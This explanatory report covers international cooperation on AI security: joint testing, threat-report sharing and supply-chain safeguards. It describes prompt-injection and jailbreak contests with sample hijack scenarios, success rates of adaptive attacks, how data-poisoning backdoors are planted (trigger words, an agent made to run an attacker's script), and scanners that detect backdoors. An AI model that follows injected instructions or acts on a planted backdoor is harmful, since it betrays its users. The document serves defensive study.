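# International cooperation on AI security: shared testing, supply-chain safeguards and norms for cyber operations

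## What AI security covers and why states are asked to cooperate on it

AI security is a part of computer security that covers two problems. People attack AI systems, for instance to make an assistant leak its user's files or to steal the model behind it. They also use AI systems to attack other computers, such as those of a bank or hospital, which may have no AI in them. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation of experts in the United States, covers both "cybersecurity for AI" and "AI for cybersecurity". It divides the latter into attack and defence, since attackers and defenders can use the same models.

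In practice the two problems overlap. A company might use an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) to monitor its network. The agent helps defend the network, but attackers can also try to trick it. Someone who steals a capable model can remove its safeguards and use it for hacking. Proposals for international cooperation therefore tend to address both problems together, although the remedies differ.

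### Attacks on AI systems

A language model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in its training data rather than rules written by a programmer, and even experts cannot fully predict how it will respond to a given input. This gives attackers openings that conventional software does not. Adversarial robustness is how well an AI system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST with a co-author from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines terms for these attacks.

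A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, someone who wants malicious code might present the request as a scene from a novel.

In a prompt injection the user is the victim. An attacker hides instructions in material that the AI system reads, and the system follows them against the user's wishes: an assistant that should summarise a web page comes across a hidden line about forwarding the user's files, and forwards them. (Vassilev and colleagues use the term more broadly and call this form "indirect".)

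Prompt injection resembles an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a surname. Programmers can prevent this by marking the surname as data, so that the database never runs it as a command. A language model offers no equivalent, because it takes in instructions and data as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), reviews current defences, such as training models to rank instructions above anything in the data. It finds that they all try to impose the distinction on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". The NCSC expects the risk to remain and advises designers to manage it, which may mean restricting what such systems do, as the news site The Record reported. One proposed fix would "massively limit the capabilities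 of AI agents", as its creator admitted.

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the system has access to. A chatbot with no tools can give a bad answer, while an agent with access to email and payments can send confidential documents or move money. Agents are now getting that access. The OECD's *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a post that gives its authors' own views, cites a March 2026 payment that Banco Santander and Mastercard described as Europe's first by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework. The post also warns that an instruction planted in an agent's memory can go unnoticed and distort its work long after the attacker has gone.

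In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training data so that the trained model behaves wrongly. For example, a seller of shoddy software might fill public forums with praise for it, hoping that future models will recommend it. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger the attacker has chosen. An image classifier with a backdoor could label pictures correctly except when a small white square appears in a corner.

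Attackers can poison a large model by controlling a much smaller share of its training data than people used to assume. The OECD post cites two findings that show this. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University showed that tampering with 0.1 per cent of the data can be enough. In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that as few as 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. One person could write that many documents, whereas 0.1 per cent of a modern training set is still an enormous amount of text. Microsoft researchers have found ways to spot some backdoored models after training, but no technique yet works reliably across all models.

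AI security includes preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has the weights can run and alter the model, so an employee who copies the file has in effect taken the whole product. The CISA and NCSC's *US-UK Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) pointed out that attackers can also reconstruct much of what a model does without the file, by sending the model many queries. A developer can limit queries or close an account, but it can't restrict how a stolen file is used, and the thief can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything.

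### Attacks carried out with AI

Nearly every large program contains mistakes that its makers have missed. Some are vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider do something the owner never allowed, such as logging in without a password. A well-meaning researcher who finds one reports it privately to those who can fix it and holds off publishing, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A criminal or spy who finds one keeps it secret and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in. As long as the maker has no fix, the flaw is called a zero-day vulnerability.

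When the maker then publishes a fix, or patch, the danger rises for many users, because an attacker can compare the new version of the program with the old one, find the flaw, and attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. Specialists call a flaw at this stage an n-day. Some owners are slow to patch through neglect, but others have good reasons. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, points to medical devices and industrial control systems, whose owners often have to involve the vendor first, and sometimes cannot patch at all and must shield the machine by other means. DeSouza runs Google's security products business and so has a commercial interest, but hospital technicians would probably agree with him on this.

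AI speeds up every step of this cycle, though not equally, and the change is most visible in finding flaws. A preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in the Firefox browser alone (WiredGov, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, 2026). Google's threat analysts counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws across all software in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, *Google*, 2026). More disclosure is partly good news, since developers can only fix flaws they know about. Attackers also exploit only a tiny fraction of flaws. They exploited 141 in those eight months, but that is already more than the 127 in all of 2025, and at that pace the 2026 total would be about two thirds higher than the year before.

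Writing a working exploit used to take time and rare expertise. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit held by an attacker that the company believed AI had produced. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the attacker was a criminal group and that the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The signs of AI involvement included a severity score that the AI had made up. Mistakes by the group probably spoiled the attack. Even so, the case fits poorly with the NCSC's expectation a year earlier that, in the near term, only highly capable states would get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations.

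Google's analysts think attackers may be gaining more from n-days than from zero-days, because AI makes it easy to compare software versions and read disclosure notices. They have not measured this, but one of their cases shows how quickly attackers can exploit a published flaw. An AI research agent found a serious flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust, and one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its publication. Five more groups had joined in by the end of the week, Greig writes.

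Even private disclosure of a software flaw may reveal too much. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw well before the public patch, given only a rough idea of what it was about. Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, often discuss a fix among maintainers before releasing it. If a rumour from those discussions is enough for an AI agent to find the flaw, projects need to rethink the practice.

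Patching gains the least from AI. AI can help write a fix, but somebody still has to test it against the systems that depend on the program and agree on a time to install it. The National Academies expect attackers to have the advantage in the near term because attackers can easily reduce their work to fewer, faster steps, while defenders have to coordinate between teams and a mistake can take down the service they are trying to protect. Over a longer period, the experts think defenders could gain the advantage, since they can see inside their own systems and attackers mostly cannot. In the meantime, Britain's cyber agency has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI finds flaws that have built up over decades, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

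### Why one state's measures fall short

A government can order its ministries to patch their software and regulate the firms on its territory, but much of what it wants to protect depends on things it does not control.

Software is the clearest case, because a flaw in Firefox exists in every country where people use it, and whoever finds the flaw can use it against any of them. The volunteers who maintain an open-source component may live in a dozen countries and answer to no single cyber agency. Training data is similar, because developers in different countries collect much of it from the same public web. Someone who plants poisoned pages there may affect several models without breaking into any company. If one of those models has open weights, which anyone can download, the fault can pass into every version that other people build on it.

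Companies also serve their models across borders. Briefly's news digest *AI agents can't pull off fully autonomous cyberattacks* recounts Anthropic's November 2025 report that Chinese spies had used its Claude Code tool to automate most of the work in attacks on around 30 companies and government bodies, a few of which succeeded. Anthropic, which ran the service, could see the pattern in the attackers' requests, while each victim could see only its own intrusion. Attackers can also route traffic through rented or hijacked machines in a third country. Investigators then need records from a server whose owner knows nothing about the attack and whose government may have no interest in it.

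Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025), in *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, base the general case for international governance on spillovers, because what one jurisdiction permits or deploys affects others. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, describe managing AI risk as a collective action problem. A firm that spends heavily on safeguards bears the cost itself, while much of the benefit goes to others and a rival that spends nothing gets to market sooner. In their view, only governments acting together can set a minimum that applies to everyone.

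Spillovers alone do not show that states should cooperate, however. Rice and Lindsey Curtet concede that global governance is slow and costly, and that it makes little sense for problems that need a quick response. A large market can also achieve a good deal alone, as the European Union does with its AI Act, which applies to companies outside the Union. Rice and Lindsey Curtet also think AI has so far changed the speed and number of attacks more than their nature, so they favour adapting existing cyber arrangements before creating new ones.

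### Who could do what

National cyber agencies, such as CISA in the United States and the NCSC in Britain, warn of threats, publish guidance and help victims respond. Their strength is practical knowledge of how networks fail. AI security institutes are newer government bodies that test what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, can do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well AI agents carry out realistic attacks. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes the institute's work with the NCSC on how defenders can use the same abilities.

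AI developers hold their models' weights and run the services, so they can spot misuse, suspend an account or delay a release. They lose most of that control once they publish a model's weights.

The G7, a group of seven large advanced democracies, can agree on priorities quickly because its members are few and on good terms, and it already has a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, can turn such priorities into common definitions and comparable testing methods. The United Nations is slower, but it includes nearly every state, even those that accuse each other of hacking. Its members have endorsed 11 voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Since 2026 they have had a permanent forum to discuss them, the Global Mechanism, which has no power to punish states that ignore the norms.

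People who accept all of this still disagree about what states should do. Some want governments to test models together, share reports of threats, and adopt common safeguards for data, models and components. Others would start by limiting the spread of AI hacking tools. Many diplomats and lawyers want to extend the UN's norms to AI, so that states can point to agreed rules when one of them misbehaves. Some people would deal with rivals only on a few narrow matters where both sides stand to lose, while others distrust agreements with rivals and would rely on national strength. Most people hold more than one of these positions. For example, a government can share test results with its allies and still keep its best hacking tools to itself.

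## The case for pooling defensive work: joint testing and shared threat reports

Many attacks work on more than one AI model, so supporters of pooling argue that it makes little sense for every company and government to search for them alone. If a prompt injection that hijacks one company's assistant also hijacks its competitors', whoever finds it has found a weakness in all of them.

The best evidence comes from public contests run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a marketing message in the inbox carries a hidden instruction to mark an email about a contract deadline as read.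 In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the assistant's reply also gave the user no hint that anything was wrong.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had succeeded against robust models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rarely true. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to hijack, worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a far less robust open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same pattern from an earlier contest with other models. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks on one model also work on another.

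This supports pooling, but developers don't benefit from it equally. The developer of a weak model gains a great deal from others' findings, while the developer of the most robust one gains little and may keep its discoveries to itself. That is one reason to have public institutes do some of the testing, since they have no model to sell.

Joint testing also makes results comparable between countries. Suppose France reports that an agent resists 90 per cent of attacks and Japan reports 70 per cent. Unless both ran the same test, nobody can tell whether the agent got worse or the attacks got better. Even the scoring method can change a result. In *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, an AI judge counted 19.6 per cent of attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check counted 15.4 per cent.

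### A joint test, step by step

Governments do much of their joint testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator around the time the name changed, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

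The network ran its first joint exercise in November 2024. A second, in February 2025, examined how well models keep to safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third and largest, later in 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the details of its design, which caused most of the difficulties.

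Singapore led the main strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers collected 156 tasks, most from public benchmarks and some written by Kenya. In some tasks, the user asks outright for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request is innocent, but a file the agent opens contains an injected instruction to send the user's money to someone else. Some tasks involve no attacker. For example, a user asks the agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which contains a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money could move.

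The testers also had to decide what would count as a pass. An agent should refuse a harmful request. When it meets an injected instruction, it should ignore the instruction and still finish the user's task, so an agent that refuses everything would fail.

Then they translated the material from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. This included the code of 132 tools. A tool could stop working if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool. They also had to adapt some details, such as replacing M-Pesa, a payment service popular in Kenya, with Airtel Money in the Hindi version.

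Singapore ran two unnamed models, a larger closed one and a smaller open-weight one, through all the tasks once. Human annotators from the institutes and two other AI models judged the results separately. The AI judges disagreed with the humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually too lenient. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

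The larger model passed an average of 46 per cent of the tasks across the languages, and the smaller one 23 per cent. The best results in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, were around 99 per cent. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is rough. Many failures were also due to incompetence. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks.

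The Farsi results are a good argument for joint testing. When the user's request was innocent, the agents behaved more safely in Farsi than in English, even if someone had planted an injection. The Canadian team that studied the results attributed this to the agents being worse at following instructions in Farsi, including the attacker's, rather than to greater caution. It expects them to become less safe as their Farsi improves. An English-speaking institute working alone would probably have tested only in English and missed this.

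Britain led a second strand, on hacking ability, to find out how much results depend on a test's settings. The testers gave two open models 119 hacking puzzles from two public collections. The models had ten tries at each puzzle, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per try. Doubling the limit barely helped. But of the 79 puzzles in the easier collection, one model solved 45 on some tries but not others, so a single try is weak evidence of whether a model can solve a given puzzle. The models also ran into faults in the test machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the puzzles they failed, which may have made them look less capable than they were.

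Even a careful report can contain errors in such details. In the results section, model E performed worse when the testers made its output more random, but in the closing advice this result is attributed to the other model, F.

The exercise showed that nine of the network's members could agree on tasks, translations and scoring. It was meant to improve methods, and Seah and colleagues do not name the models, so companies cannot use the results to choose between agents.

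The United States was not among the nine, although its testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), supplied software for the hacking puzzles. CAISI (2026) says it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. In 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance advises independent testers to decide what a test should show before choosing a benchmark, keep settings comparable, and work hard enough with a model to bring out what it can do. The network plans to turn to agents next.

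### Why a fixed test overstates robustness

Agreeing on a single test is also risky, because developers can prepare for that test while attackers can use other methods.

In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* compared existing attacks on an AI agent with new ones written by specialists from CAISI and AISI. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the best models at resisting prompt injection. The comparison used AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich in which an agent does everyday jobs, such as handling email, and comes across planted instructions. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The specialists wrote their attacks for this particular model, developing them on some tasks and measuring the results on others they had set aside. Their best attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks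 also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack settings, although the specialists had not designed them for those settings.

Repeating an attack also helps attackers, because a model may respond differently each time. CAISI tested five attacks with goals ranging from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. On average, they succeeded 57 per cent of the time with a single try and 80 per cent with 25 tries.

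CAISI released its improved version of the test, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* now offers it as part of AISI's open testing software, so anyone can run it on their own agent. This small-scale pooling evidently did not require a treaty.

The earlier of the two Gray Swan contests, in March and April 2025, extended the comparison to 22 models. AISI sponsored it along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails. The participants succeeded against every model in every kind of scenario they tried.

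The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. On the first try, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. After ten tries, most models had broken them in nearly all scenarios. Two of the 19 had not been in the contest, so their developers saw how they handled attacks written for other models.

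CAISI helped to analyse the later contest, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. (Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its faults.) This makes it hard for a network to compare results, since the scores may come from different sets of attacks. A sensible compromise would be to agree on the procedure: what the attackers know, how many tries they get, and what counts as success. Testers could then replace the attacks regularly and retest older models each time.

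### How current models do

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks from the Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude.

Some open-weight models look just as good on a fixed test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes two tests in which the company planted one standard message, supposedly from the user, in material that agents read. The message succeeded in at most 0.2 per cent of runs against three Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

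Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same three models against a group of AI agents that could adapt their attack after each failure. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios and hijacked each of the three models in 99 of them. They hijacked Google's own Gemini 4 Argon in about a third.

| Model | One fixed message: share of runs hijacked, *Beam Model Technical Report* | Adaptive attack: share of scenarios hijacked within 320 tries, Kurakin and colleagues |
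|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% to 0.2% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% to 0.1% | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | not tested | 34% |

Persistence explains only part of the gap. Reflection's message asked for harmful actions, such as forwarding a security code. Kurakin and colleagues asked for harmless ones, such as having an agent that was booking a tutoring session record someone's vital signs. A model might do that but refuse to forward a security code. They also switched off the additional defences that Google puts around Gemini, and they did not test OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Still, these differences probably can't account for a jump from almost zero to 99 per cent, and Reflection cautions that its figures do not cover attackers who adapt.

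Test results depend heavily on how capable the attacker is. Weaker models almost never hijacked Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries, but when Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios. An unchanged model could therefore pass a test in January and fail it in June because a better attacker has come out.

Customers also cannot assume that the most capable model is the safest. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 26.3 per cent of runs against GPT-5, compared with 8.4 per cent against the smaller GPT-5-Nano and 12.6 per cent against the later GPT-5.4.

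### Sharing reports of weaknesses

Tests happen only occasionally, so between them defenders depend on each other to report new attacks. For ordinary software, they have a well-established system, the CVE catalogue, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. An entry typically names the product and the affected versions, so the owner of a server can check whether it runs one of them and, if so, install the fix.

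Weaknesses in AI models fit this system badly. A model's behaviour comes from its training, so there may be no faulty line of code to point to, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which draws on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. Fixing a weakness may mean retraining the model, which is expensive and can make the model worse at its ordinary work, and sometimes no fix exists. Musser and colleagues therefore expected that developers would leave some systems online with known weaknesses and try to limit the damage.

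Version numbers are also less useful, because some companies update their models constantly with new data and others run many slightly different copies. An attack or a remedy that works on one version may fail on another. It can even be unclear whether something is a weakness. For example, wearing sunglasses can defeat facial recognition, but few people would call that an attack.

The experiments above suggest that a useful report would include the text of the attack, the model's version and settings, the tools the agent could use, and how often the attack worked in how many tries. The success rate matters because an attack that worked once may be hard to repeat. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, many successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model. A report is more useful still if it also covers whether the attack works on other models and what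 stops it.

Several channels for such reports exist or are planned. Individual companies take reports from outsiders, as Google does from security researchers through its AI Vulnerability Reward Program. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

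MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with examples. Because ATLAS is organised by technique, it can cover weaknesses that are not tied to a particular version of a product. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information-sharing centre to share warnings about threats to critical infrastructure, like the centres that banks and power companies already use to warn each other.

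These arrangements leave out many organisations. The forum's agreement is for its members, and the planned American centre is for American infrastructure. A small company that builds agents on someone else's model, or a hospital in a country outside these groups, may not hear of a weakness until it becomes public. The developers of the three Chinese models that did so badly against Google DeepMind's attack are also outside the forum, although companies worldwide can download and use their models. It is harder to decide whether Western institutes should warn these developers, since some findings would also help a rival to attack.

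#### Secrecy, competition law and liability

The text of an attack is useful to both defenders and attackers, so the organisers of the later contest gave different groups different amounts of data. Companies that took part received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones. Government institutes, including AISI and CAISI, received everything. Other developers can ask to have a model tested without seeing the attacks. The organisers published only 95 attacks, which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models, so this choice protected users of the closed models better than users of Qwen.

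Secrecy about attack tools can also lead defenders to underestimate the danger. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to compare their method with earlier ones but could reproduce only one, because most researchers withhold their attack tools for fear of misuse. That public tool broke an older Gemini model, with Google's additional defences switched on, in 2 of 80 scenarios. The team's own method broke it in 6, with at most 25 tries per scenario.

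Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", according to AISI's account of the Seoul meeting. Testers would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold jailbreaks and dangerous data. This seems a reasonable default, partly because published test material can end up in future models' training data and spoil the test.

Competition law is probably a smaller obstacle than it looks. Competitors have to be careful about what they discuss, but the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission stated in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A prompt that hijacks an agent is much closer to that kind of information than to pricing information. Warnings about an unreleased model's capabilities are more sensitive, because competitors could use them to work out when it will launch.

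Liability may do more to keep companies quiet. A company that reports a weakness it cannot fix creates evidence for anyone who later sues it. Participants in the workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report wanted American agencies to clarify how their existing rules apply to AI security, though they saw no need to change anti-hacking laws. Legal protection for companies that report promptly would encourage openness, but if it were too broad, it would also shield a company that had known about a weakness for months and done nothing.

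Testing can itself cause incidents. Shepparton News reported that OpenAI disclosed that an outside testing company, Irregular, had misconfigured a test involving its agents. OpenAI promised to work with national institutes, other developers and independent testers on safer practices for high-risk tests.

### The OECD post's four building blocks

The OECD post on collective AI security proposes that the G7 and the OECD bring these efforts together, and it lists four building blocks.

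The post calls for shared benchmarks and testing environments so that countries can measure prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning and weaknesses in agents in the same way. It also recommends that tests include automated attacks that improve over time, which fits the evidence from CAISI and Google DeepMind. Finally, it calls for better channels for reporting AI weaknesses, so that attack techniques and remedies can be shared without exposing sensitive details.

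The remaining building blocks are common reference points for secure design, including standards for protecting model weights, and regular discussions between governments, companies and researchers. Discussions are easy to propose, but these would start with some common ground, because companies and cyber agencies both recognise the problem of agents with too many permissions.

Much of this was proposed years ago. In July 2022, Stanford and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held the workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report. Most participants wanted organisations that use AI to set up information-sharing arrangements, and they urged AI researchers and security practitioners to work more closely together. They also wanted governments to go beyond writing standards and provide places to test models, or make audits possible. They aimed their recommendations mainly at companies,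 researchers and American agencies, whereas the OECD post is about cooperation between countries.

Testing has advanced a lot since then, with public contests, shared software and three international exercises. Reporting has advanced more slowly, and the OECD post still treats reliable channels as something to be built. Free-riding is probably a major reason. Companies have a reason to join contests because they receive the attacks on their own models. But a company that finds a weakness by itself can fix its own model without telling anyone, and the OECD post proposes no duty to report.

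## The case for common safeguards on data, models and components

Reporting a weakness helps only after someone has found it. Supporters of common safeguards want to make tampering harder, and to make it easier to identify who is exposed when it happens.

Developers in different countries share a lot of code, web data and open-weight models. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97 per cent of the documents in one large open dataset, Dolma 3, and all of those in two others, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Even a careful developer can therefore inherit other developers' mistakes, so supporters of common safeguards want suppliers everywhere to meet a minimum standard.

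### Where tampering can enter

A developer begins with a crawl, a copy of billions of web pages, and filters out spam and duplicates. Attackers can plant text in this data by getting it onto pages that a crawler will visit. In pretraining, the developer trains a model on what remains. In post-training, the model learns from examples to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Outside contractors often supply these examples, and an attacker could infiltrate a contractor.

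Training produces a file of weights, which an intruder could alter in storage or swap for another on its way to a customer. If the weights are open, other people fine-tune the model (train it a little more for a purpose such as answering legal questions) and publish their own versions. Any of them can add a fault, and few will check for existing ones. Companies make agents by connecting models to code libraries, databases and tools, all of which give attackers more ways in.

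An attacker can also hide ordinary malware in a model file that runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners can catch this, according to a Microsoft post on backdoored models. A backdoor in the weights is harder to find because it consists of numbers rather than malicious code.

### How much poison it takes

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could cheaply replace images in a training dataset. Many image datasets were lists of links and captions, and each developer downloaded the pictures separately, sometimes years later. By then some of the web addresses had expired, and anyone could buy them and put up different pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

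Wikipedia had a different weakness because it copied its articles for public download in a predictable order. Moderators usually revert vandalism within minutes, but an attacker could edit a page just before it was copied, and the copy would keep the edit after moderators had removed it from the site. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

The finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets), then several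 hundred random tokens. The team wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000. That was 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens.

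The study provides less evidence about dangerous backdoors, since gibberish is only a nuisance. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives realistic post-training. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, writes in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviour such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The figure of 250 probably also varies, since experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) indicate that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and how far its training has progressed.

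An attacker must also get the documents past the crawler and the filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted under articles and blog posts. They found comments on 3.4 per cent of crawled pages. About 72 per cent of planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5 per cent of those pages then passed the filters used for Dolma 3. Multiplied, these figures give a chance of about 0.13 per cent per attempt. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training data would need about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated commenting software.

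That probably underestimates the work involved. Graf and colleagues simulated the attack to avoid harming real sites, so moderators had no chance to delete the comments. The comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 2025 study, so 250 of them might have less effect.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues examine whether a planted backdoor can do real harm. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of which they had poisoned. They then put the models through clean post-training and turned them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time.

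One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on Anthropic's machines, so an attacker would not need access to those machines. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 per cent of prompts, compared with 13.1 per cent for the smallest. Without a trigger it almost never did, and ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the problem.

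The most effective poisoned data was plain prose, such as a note about a software update that mentioned the command as a routine step. Sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger worked on only 3.2 per cent of prompts. The prose is also harder for defenders to filter out.

However, 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or roughly half a million documents of the kind the team used. When the team used only 2,500 documents, which held about as much text as the 250 in the 2025 study, the agent issued the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts. That result came from a single training run with a weaker trigger, a string of rare characters. A few hundred pages can therefore plant a crude backdoor, but nobody has shown that they can plant a reliable and dangerous one.

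The effect of model size is also unsettled. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were easier to poison. Graf and colleagues tried to make models favour one company over its rival, and found that post-training removed more of the bias in larger models. The two teams planted different behaviours and tested models far smaller than today's frontier models.

### Finding a backdoor after training

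Filters may miss some poisoned data, so defenders also want to inspect the finished model. Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, relies on models memorising some of their training data. A backdoored model tends to output fragments of the examples that poisoned it when given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation. The scanner searches these fragments for strings that behave like triggers, meaning that the model focuses on them almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and its answers become unusually predictable. The scanner does not need to find the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to activate the backdoor.

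The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, according to Khilar's *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). The scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other kinds of backdoor. It also needs access to the weights, so a customer who only rents access to a model can't use it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to detect backdoors without relying on memorised examples. The team trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on thousands of harmless prompts. This copy never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger. In one test, gushing praise of Harry Potter triggered the backdoor, and the models differed far more on such prompts than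 on similar ones that did not trigger it. Microsoft's scanner found only weak signs of a backdoor that the team had trained.

Defenders still need test prompts that are near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts and added a few of their own that were close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible when the trigger is Harry Potter, but less so when it is a string of rare characters.

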